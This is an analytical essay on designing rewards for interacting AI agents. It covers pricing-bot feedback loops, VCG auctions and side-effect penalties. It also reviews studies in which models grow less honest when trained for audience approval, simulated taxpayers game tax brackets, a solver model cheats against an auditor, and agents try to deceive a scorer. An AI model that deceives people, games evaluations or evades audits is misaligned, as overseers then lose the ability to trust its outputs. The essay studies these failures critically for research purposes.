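Harm can also build up through feedback, when each agent reacts to what another has just done. Manheim cites a case from April 2011, when the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

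Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April and concluded that two sellers' software was reacting to each other, January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports. Druett (2011) quotes his description of the cycle. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by:

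*0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268*

At about 27% a round, prices double roughly every three days. Ten rounds would raise bordeebook's price from $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, so Eisen's explanation fits the prices very well. Starting from $50, the loop would have needed about 45 days to reach the price he first saw. The loop ended when profnath noticed and lowered its price.

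Each rule produces a stable price if the rival's price is fixed. Against a rival that always charges $50, profnath's rule gives $49.92 and bordeebook's gives $63.53. When the two sellers use their rules against each other, prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. If bordeebook had charged 0.1% more than profnath instead of 27%, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

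Both rules also had a plausible purpose. Eisen guessed that profnath owned the book and wanted to undercut its rival slightly. He thought bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if someone ordered it, so it needed a margin.

A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the loop. The episode did little damage because readers could still buy a used copy, but the same rules could have cost the sellers money. Manheim mentions comments under Eisen's post suggesting that buyers could get discounts by manipulating the prices that badly built pricing software follows.

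Language-model sellers can also drive prices down too far. In the simulations of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), firms undercut each other until the market collapsed, and larger models were not reliably better at avoiding this. The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters to act as a stabilising firm, which also helped competitors without that training. Customers benefit from a price war while it lasts, so the harm depends on firms going out of business. *Agent Bazaar* leaves out differences between products and argues that the complexity of real markets would probably make such failures worse. That is debatable, because sellers of different products usually have less reason to match every price cut.

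### Competing for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. They had two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

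For each item, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments.

They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task and had another model, GPT-4o, flag problems. The table gives results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience had no preference for the trained model.

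| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
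| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Both models' posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often. Added figures in Llama's posts were the only problem that became less common.

The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs that 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the simpler training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. El and Zou repeat both pairings in the abstract on the website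 of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. When the figures are paired correctly, success and problems still rise together in most cases.

El and Zou count any figure that does not appear in the source as disinformation. One post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the article gave at least 78, which is a real error, but a true figure from the model's training data would count too. The populism check looks for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate might use sincerely. The labels therefore measure departures from the source and a style of speech better than they measure lying. A comparison with human judgement found few errors in most of the labels, but it covered only 20 examples per label. That is too few to rule out a 1% error rate, which would matter when GPT-4o flags only 1% or 2% of pitches.

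Deception also seems to explain little of the rise in Llama's win rate. Its rate of misleading pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9. Even if the extra misleading pitches won every time instead of half the time, they would add less than 0.2 points to the win rate. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps style. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its win rate barely moved. Deception therefore looks more like a by-product of training than the way the models win, so a seller might be able to filter out the false claims and keep most of the advantage.

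### Would real audiences respond the same way?

The simulated audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won over this audience too, but the side effects changed. These are the average relative changes across both models and both training methods:

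| Problem | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Added figures in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Added figures on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | +22.1% | −5.7% |

El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the other increases depend on how they describe the audience. Even the first two are somewhat uncertain, because El and Zou averaged three rounds of flagging, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

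They also tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 people, who compared pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. The paper's significance test understates the uncertainty, because it treats all 925 choices as independent although they came from the same 38 people and 49 products. Still, this is decent evidence that the simulated customers predicted real preferences in this task. It doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6% only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, and nobody asked the participants to judge accuracy. Unlike the participants, real customers can also return a product or write a bad review.

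*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about simulated people. In its simulated auctions, the smallest model produced more human-like markets than the two larger ones, so replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better model would not necessarily make the audience more realistic. This concern matters less if AI assistants start shopping for people, a possibility that El and Zou discuss, because the customers would then be language models too.

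The experiment also contains less competition than the paper's title suggests. Both versions of each message come from the same model, and no rival adapts. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' approval could get the same result. Competition would matter if a seller that lost 56% of contests to a trained rival then trained its own model. Each seller would again win about 50% of contests, and customers would read more misleading pitches than before. This race to the bottom is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

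Later work comes closer to testing competition itself. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their own strategies while bidding against each other drifted towards deception without being told to deceive. That study also relied on a text-only simulation and on language models as judges. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tests each of 12 leading models both among competitors and alone, without first training them to win, so it can separate the effect of competition from that of training. The paper describes El and Zou's pattern as untested under these conditions, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of their experiment.

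### Penalties for side effects

A robot that takes the shortest path across a room may break a vase, because its reward does not mention vases. Researchers call this a negative side effect. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

*new reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline*

The baseline is often the state that would have resulted had the robot done nothing, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018, which defines the deviation as the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty because the robot can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in the agent's ability to obtain a set of other rewards. In some simple problems, even randomly chosen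 rewards prevented side effects.

These methods protect the environment from one agent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied only a single agent's side effects and left side effects from several agents as an open problem.

On the shared server, any limit above zero on each agent's impact fails once there are enough agents, because it does not limit the total. Suppose the designer penalises an agent by x²/24 for running x jobs. Its reward is then x − x²/24, which is highest at 12 jobs. Each agent stops there, but nine of them still crash the server. Doubling the penalty makes each agent stop at 6 jobs, which is safe for 16 agents, but a seventeenth brings the total to 102 jobs and the goal to −92.

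A limit of T divided by the number of agents would work, but the designer has to know both numbers and tighten the limit whenever an agent joins. This limit also wastes capacity when most agents are idle. With 20 agents, each could run 5 jobs, so three busy agents would use only 15% of what the server can handle.

A penalty based on the state of the whole server might work better, since a crash changes that state drastically. But an agent that trained alone has never seen its 12 jobs crash a server, so it has no reason to expect a crash.

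### Teaching an agent to consider others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation consider only the acting agent's own future abilities. They add other agents' expected rewards to its reward instead:

*new reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × others' expected reward*

They call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. In one test, two agents on a grid each had to build a box in a factory that they could enter only with a key, and there was only one key. The first agent learned, while the second followed fixed rules. Each step cost a point, and failing to build a box cost the second agent 100. With α₁ at 1, the results depended on α₂:

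| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, and this spares the second a loss of 90. Any α₂ above 1/90 (about 0.011) is therefore enough for the first agent to return it. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. Very little consideration for the second agent was enough to get all of the benefit, because the harm was large and avoiding it took only 1 point.

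The designer still has to decide whose interests count. In another example, an agent with a high caring coefficient for one neighbour gave up 50 points to build a fence around that neighbour's garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. The acting agent also has to estimate what others want. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent did this by imagining itself in the other agent's position. This works only if the two agents value similar things.

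Consideration is less useful on the shared server, because those agents already share a goal but lack information about each other. The experiment with the key also avoids the difficulty of several agents learning at once. If both agents had cared more about the other than about themselves, each might have waited for the other to take the key.

### Dividing the blame among robots

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause harm only in combination. One robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor without much trouble, but several doing so at once block the corridor for human workers.

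Their method, RECON, gives a central monitor the information that the individual robots lack. Each robot first plans its own task. The monitor then calculates a joint penalty for the combined plans and assigns each robot a share, based on how much that robot could have reduced the penalty by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. Finally, the robots plan again, each trying to reduce its share without doing its task any worse.

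Suppose the joint penalty is 6 and the highest possible penalty is 10. Robot A could have reduced the penalty by 4, to 2, and robot B could not have reduced it at all. Apart from a tiny correction, RECON gives A a score of (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and B a score of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. It then divides the penalty in proportion to these scores, so A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. The formula penalises A more, as intended, but B still bears over 40% of a penalty it could not have reduced.

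Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method on two real robots making deliveries, on a map where they could not avoid every side effect:

| Method | Side-effect states encountered |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward, adapted from *Be Considerate* | 46.83% |
| RECON | 10.33% |

RECON's advantage is large, but the comparison may be unfair to the alternatives. The version of RECON in this test used a learned model to extend the penalties to situations outside the original plans, and the paper describes nothing similar for the other methods. The paper's difference reward also compares the joint penalty with the highest one a robot could have caused, while the standard version compares it with the penalty in the robot's absence, so the poor result is weak evidence about the standard version. RECON also produced lower penalties than the alternatives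 in three simulated settings where only half of the robots changed their plans. The basic version of RECON took about 12 minutes to run with 100 robots in a simulated warehouse.

These settings are less severe than Manheim's threshold. The penalty levels off as more robots join in, so the eleventh robot in a corridor adds little, whereas the ninth agent on the server does nearly all the damage. The monitor also has to know the side effects beforehand. Because each robot puts its task first, RECON helps only where robots can do the same work in a less harmful way, such as by taking another route. Agents on the server would never cut jobs under this rule, because the jobs are their task.

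### Charging each agent for its marginal harm

A designer can instead let an agent put its own task first but charge it for the loss it causes to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It would solve the problem of the shared API credits. If B uses credits sparingly, A finishes 2 more tasks by using them freely, but B finishes 4 fewer, so a charge of 4 leaves A worse off by 2. If B uses credits freely, A's free use makes B finish 5 fewer tasks, so A ends up with 3 − 5 = −2, compared with 2 for being sparing. The same holds for B, so both agents use credits sparingly and finish 6 tasks each, and neither incurs a charge.

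Marginal harm is harder to use where there is a threshold. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines an agent's marginal inefficiency as the improvement in the group's result if that agent alone had acted as well as possible while the others did what they did. On the server, where the best possible goal is 110, this gives:

| Agents running 12 jobs each | Group's shortfall from 110 | Each agent's marginal inefficiency | Sum over all agents |
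|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 208 | 208 | 1,872 |
| 10 | 220 | 12 | 120 |

With nine agents, any one of them could have prevented the whole loss by cutting to 4 jobs, so each bears all of the blame. A charge based on marginal harm is far more than enough to make an agent cut back. With ten agents, no single agent can prevent the crash, because the other nine already run 108 jobs, so an agent that stops completely improves the goal by only 12.

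If the charge is also 12, it cancels the 12 that the agent earns from its jobs, so the agent does equally well whether it runs them or stops. Two agents that cut back together could still save the server. Charges for marginal harm can therefore discourage agents from crossing the threshold but may not bring them back once they are well past it.

To calculate the charge, the designer also has to know the threshold. A designer who knows it could instead issue 100 permits, one per job, and let the agents divide them, much as the US capped sulphur dioxide from power plants. Charges make more sense when harm rises gradually and the designer can estimate the harm from each extra action but doesn't know the best total number of actions.

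## Designing and revising rewards for agents that respond to one another

To charge an agent for the harm it does to others, a designer has to know how large the harm is. Often only the other agents know, and they have a reason to exaggerate if their answers affect what anyone pays. The designer therefore wants a rule that is incentive compatible, which means that, if the rule's assumptions hold, each agent does best by acting as the designer intends, in this case by reporting the harm honestly.

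### An auction that rewards honest bids

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed such a rule for selling a single item. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, explain that a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 7 loses to a rival who bids 8, and misses a gain of 2. Bidding 12 instead of 10 changes the outcome only if the rival bids between 10 and 12, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them.

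The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends this to several items. Bidders state what each item and each combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the loss its presence causes the others:

*price for bidder n = the others' best total without n − the others' total with n*

Bidder n's gain, the value of its items to n minus this price, equals the total value with n minus the best total without n. This is the difference reward used for teams, so n can raise its gain only by raising the total. Honest bidding is therefore best for each bidder, whatever the others bid.

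Suppose an auctioneer sells two items. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 10, while bidders 2 and 3 each want one item and value it at 2. With honest bids, bidder 1 gets both items. Without bidder 1, bidders 2 and 3 would have got items worth a total of 4 to them, so bidder 1 pays 4.

| Bids by 2 and 3 | Who wins | Prices | True value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 1 pays 4 | 10 |
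| 10 and 2 | Bidders 2 and 3 | Bidder 2 pays 8, bidder 3 pays 0 | 4 |
| 10 and 10 | Bidders 2 and 3 | Both pay 0 | 4 |

If only bidder 2 exaggerates, it pays 8 for something worth 2. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 10, they win and pay nothing. The best total value for the others is 10 without bidder 2, and bidder 3's item also counts as 10 when bidder 2 takes part. Bidder 2 therefore appears to take nothing from the others, so it pays nothing. The same holds for bidder 3. The seller loses 4, and the items go to bidders who together value them at 4 instead of 10.

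This needs some trust, because a partner that quietly went back to an honest bid would still win for nothing and leave the other to pay 8. A single bidder can do the same without trusting anyone by entering under two names. If it values each item at 2 and enters as "bidder 2" and "bidder 3", it gets both for nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom give the same example with two radio-spectrum licences and bids in billions of dollars. *Exploring Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* (2016) has a version with producers selling power, in which a participant that would have lost under its own name enters under four names and collects 40,000 Swiss francs for each.

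The bids alone don't reveal the trick, because two bidders who each really valued an item at 10 would submit the same bids and also get the items for free under the rule.

### What it costs to close the loophole

The trick works because bidder 1 wants both items or neither. If it instead valued each item at 5, bidders 2 and 3 could still win by bidding 10, but each would pay 5 for an item worth 2. Ausubel and Milgrom show that false names and collusion by losing bidders are no longer profitable when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, as bidder 1 would here. If even one bidder doesn't, these tactics can be profitable again for some values of the other bidders. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names never help a bidder if, for its rivals taken together, each additional item adds no more value than the one before. It isn't enough for each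 rival to meet this condition separately.

A designer usually can't choose what bidders want, and changing the auction rule can sacrifice much of the sale's value. Under weak assumptions, VCG is the only rule that makes honesty best for every bidder whatever the others do, always gives the items to those who value them most, and charges losers nothing. A rule that resists false names has to give up one of these properties. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any auction of *m* items that resists false names delivers at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value in the worst case. This limit is two-thirds for two items and a fifth for nine, though an ordinary sale might lose much less.

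Collusion may also do less damage than the example suggests. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion substantially harms a VCG auction only when the colluding group is large. But colluders in the paper's model never win more items than they would by bidding honestly, so the model evidently excludes buyers like bidder 1.

A rule that makes honesty the best strategy does not ensure that agents are honest, even without collusion, because they have to recognise that honesty is best for them. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), bids by language-model agents differed from the agents' own values by $3.20 on average. Two simpler presentations of the payoffs reduced the gap to $1.95 and $1.29, although the evidence for these reductions is borderline after correcting for the twenty changes the researchers tried. Prompting agents to consider what their rivals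 might do widened the gap. Another prompt made agents write far more about worst cases but hardly changed their bids, so an agent's stated reasoning may be a poor guide to how it will bid.

Ausubel and Milgrom describe VCG as giving the right incentives "with a fixed set of bidders". That condition is hard to meet when the bidders are software. The proof assumes that each bidder is one party that acts alone and can only choose a bid, so it doesn't cover an agent that opens a second account, agrees on bids beforehand or merges with a rival. Checking identities would restore the assumption that each bidder is one party, but two separate owners could still coordinate their bids. These gaps will matter more if AI agents bid often. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) already describes an auction in which language models bid for influence over the next word of a shared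 text.

### Weaker rewards for what can be measured

Most rewards are given for work rather than reports, and the designer can usually measure only some aspects of that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued for a fixed salary because they feared that teachers would drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing.

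Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure how quickly the job gets done but not how carefully. In the model, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and has no preference about how to divide them between speed and care. Careless work is worthless, however fast. With a fixed wage, the contractor follows the homeowner's instructions and spends some time on each. With any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor earns more by spending every hour on speed, which makes the job worthless, so the best bonus is zero.

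The result is so extreme because an hour spent on one task replaces an hour on the other exactly. When tasks compete less directly, some reward for the measured task can be right. If the agent doesn't mind risk and receives no reward for the unmeasured task, the best reward for each unit of measured work is:

*value of the measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces*

Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 3 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, which is worth 4 per unit. The best reward for a unit of measured work is then 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. A reward of 3 would produce more measured work but a worse overall result. If each unit of measured work displaced a full unit of unmeasured work, the best reward would be −1, so the designer would want to discourage measured work even though it is useful. If each unit instead led the agent to do half a unit more unmeasured work,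 the best reward would be 5.

Real contracts fit the theory fairly well. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, whereas managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to ownership, since franchisees already care about the long-term value of a business they own, while a manager on commission might neglect it. Companies could have other reasons for the difference, though.

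A language model that has already learned to follow instructions is a little like the contractor on a fixed wage, in that it does many things reasonably well without a separate reward for each. A designer who can measure only speed may therefore do better to ask the model for a good job and not train on speed at all. This doesn't work if the agent still has to learn the task, because it learns nothing from a reward that stays the same whatever it does.

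Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two further remedies. One is to remove the competing activity, for example by limiting what an employee may do on company time. Similarly, a designer could withhold a tool that an AI agent could use to raise its score. The other is to assign the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another, and to give strong rewards only to the first agent. A firm could reward one agent for the number of suspected bugs it finds and let a second, with no such reward, decide which are worth fixing. But many tasks can't be divided this way. For example, the agent that writes a program also determines how readable it is.

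### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI and claim that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent acts as if each quality had a weight:

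*weight of a checked quality = λr + (1 − λ)w*

*weight of an unchecked quality = (1 − λ)w*

Here *w* is what the quality is worth to the designer, *r* is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unchecked qualities than the designer wants whenever λ is above 0.

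That settles the direction of the error but not its size. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, the evaluation checks one of them, *w* and *r* are both 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 10 units of effort:

| λ | Effort on checked quality | Effort on unchecked quality | Total quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 5% |
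| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | 23% |

When λ is 0.5, the agent badly neglects the unchecked quality, but the designer loses only 5%, so even an inevitable distortion can cause little loss.

The example also contradicts one of the paper's corollaries, which states that a checked quality gets too little effort if its weight in the evaluation is below its true value. If *r* is lowered to 0.9 with λ at 0.5, the checked quality still gets 7.8 units of effort instead of 5. Effort depends on the relative weights of the two qualities, and the other quality's weight has fallen much further.

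A larger weakness is that Wang and Huang treat any finite evaluation as incomplete. They argue that a single overall score cannot help, because it compresses many qualities into one number. But the designer's goal in their model is also one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. If the score equalled that sum, the agent would have no reason to distort anything. The theorem requires the assumption that the evaluation omits some qualities altogether. That assumption is realistic, but it doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite.

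Wang and Huang's second proof shows that, as the number of tools an agent has grows, the share of possible problems that engineers check falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. Each tool can go wrong alone, and each pair can go wrong together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. Engineers who manage five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

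The paper also claims that reward hacking gets worse without limit. This claim assumes that distortion always grows as coverage falls. The paper attributes that assumption to its first proof, but the proof does not establish it. Counting unchecked interactions also gives them all equal weight, though many may hardly matter.

Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Below that level, more capability helps the designer, but just above it, more capability could make the result worse. They have not proved that such a threshold exists in general. The OpenAI agents that spent days trying to deceive a scorer are evidence that agents sometimes attack an evaluation, but not that they start at a particular level of capability. The paper contains no experiments and considers only one agent, so it leaves open whether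 several agents would make the neglect worse by competing or reduce it by checking each other.

### Taxes that learn from taxpayers

If no fixed reward is right for long, a designer can watch how agents respond and revise the reward. A well-known early attempt is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce and elsewhere built to design income taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small world whose inhabitants gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of a year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among everyone.

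In an inner loop, the agents learn by trial and error to earn the most after-tax income for the least labour. In an outer loop, the planner learns which taxes lead to the best result for everyone once the agents have responded. The loops can easily destabilise each other, because each tax change alters what the agents should do, and their half-learned responses mislead the planner. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs gradually and exposed the agents to random taxes before the planner began to learn.

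They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, write it as:

*tax rate at income z = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)*

G is the weight society gives to extra income for people who earn more than z. The value of a is higher when there are fewer very large incomes above z. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

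In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as Saez. In the world with trade, it did better:

| Number of agents | Gain over Saez in average welfare, weighted towards the poor | Gain over Saez in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues treated the formula fairly by giving it the elasticity that worked best, which was about 3. A standard estimate from the agents' incomes was 0.87. Much of this gap arose because the formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder had an externality. It led the builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the two least skilled agents, although neither earned enough to pay the higher rate.

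High earners also learned to game the taxes by moving work from one tax year to another so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 140 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 300 in the second, it pays 90.

This works only if tax rates fall somewhere as income rises, as they did under the planner's taxes. Zheng and colleagues did not see it under a progressive schedule modelled on US federal tax, where an uneven income usually means paying more tax. The planner still got the best overall results because it had trained with agents that used the trick, and so set taxes that accounted for the gaming.

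### Revising rewards for language-model agents

Karten and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with up to 100 workers, each a copy of a small Llama model with a different life story. Another copy acted as planner and revised the taxes after reading how the workers had responded. The length of the tax year mattered a great deal:

| Steps between revisions | Share of the best known welfare |
|---|---|
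| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a tax change, so a planner that revised taxes sooner was judging them by behaviour that was still adjusting. Waiting longer than 128 steps brought no benefit, and outside a simulation it would give agents more time to exploit a bad rule.

In the paper's experiments, the planner raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, while a tax schedule based on Saez raised it by 114%. The abstract nevertheless claims an improvement over Saez's taxes. The Saez result isn't independent of the planner's, because the researchers found the Saez schedule by searching from the planner's solution.

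When Karten and colleagues let three workers elect the planner, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Agents with influence over the reward can therefore use that influence against one another, even if nobody games the tax.

Other researchers have tried to prove that revision works. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), a planner announces a reward, infers the agents' preferences from their responses and revises the reward. Its average performance approaches that of a planner that knew the preferences from the start. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that a similar two-level method converges for a class of problems.

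Such proofs rely on assumptions about how the agents respond. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), for instance, assumes that the agents play the equilibrium of each round's game. An agent that looked further ahead might hold back now to make the planner think the agent needs a larger reward. The Russian chemical plants exploited their baseline in much the same way.

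In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) used revised rewards to train a pair of language models. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to check each answer. Suppose the solver gains 1 when it cheats by giving a persuasive wrong answer, and loses 5 if an audit exposes it. The auditor gains 10 for each wrong answer it catches and loses 2 for each audit. If the auditor checks more than 20% of answers, the solver loses on average by cheating. If the solver cheats on fewer than 20% of answers, the auditor loses on average by checking. In the only equilibrium, the solver cheats on exactly 20% of answers and the auditor checks exactly 20%.

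| | Answers audited | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 20% | 20% |
| Double the solver's penalty | 10% | 20% |
| Double the auditor's reward | 20% | 10% |

In equilibrium, doubling the solver's penalty lets the auditor check less often but does not make the solver more honest. To make the solver more honest, the designer has to raise the auditor's reward. The designer could not work this out from the solver's reward alone.

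Learning agents may not settle at this point. When the solver becomes honest, the auditor learns to stop checking, and the solver can again gain by cheating. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add an outer loop that trains both models for a while under one set of rewards, measures their performance by the designer's standards, and uses the result to choose the next set. Those standards rank a correct answer first and an undetected wrong answer last, with an admission of ignorance in between.

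The pair learned to write and check code. Agarwal and colleagues report up to 52% fewer hallucinations than the best alternative, and 32% fewer than a fixed right-or-wrong reward on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The solver also kept answering, whereas solvers trained without an auditor came to decline almost every question. These results show that the method can work, but they are relative reductions for one 7-billion-parameter model, so it may not keep working with stronger agents.

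The researchers want to keep the pair near a state where the solver is honest and the auditor rarely checks, even though the solver would gain by cheating there. They argue that changing rewards can do this because training alters the models' behaviour only gradually. This may not work if a model notices during a task that audits have become rare, because it could take advantage of that without further training.

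Language models can also act as the designer, as Karten's planner did. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), one model writes rules for other models but can change only their instructions and how they communicate, not their payoffs.

### Testing a reward on a population of agents

A designer who can simulate the agents together can test a reward before using it and find failures that examining agents one at a time would miss. In the AI Economist, the designers saw simulated taxpayers shift income between years, which no one had programmed them to do. A test of Manheim's shared server would have revealed the crash with nine agents but missed it with eight. The test therefore has to include somewhat more agents than are expected in use.

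Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's objection that predictions from past behaviour fail when a new policy changes that behaviour. This is right inside the simulation, because the agents relearn how to respond to each tax. But they can respond only with the actions the programmers gave them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on the agents having no other responses, and on how the researchers define welfare. The simulated builders could delay a house until next year, but not move abroad or put their income in someone else's name.

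The first *AI Economist* paper (2020) reported that, in simulation, the planner's taxes achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the alternatives, including Saez. When people recruited online took the agents' place, the trade-off was only about as good as under Saez, although the planner's taxes did better on welfare weighted towards the poor.

Later results also suggest that good taxes depend on who is paying them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the planner set different taxes for four agents than for ten, and the taxes also varied with which agents lived near the best resources. The researchers take this as evidence that the method adapts, but it is also a reason to doubt that taxes tuned to one group will suit another.

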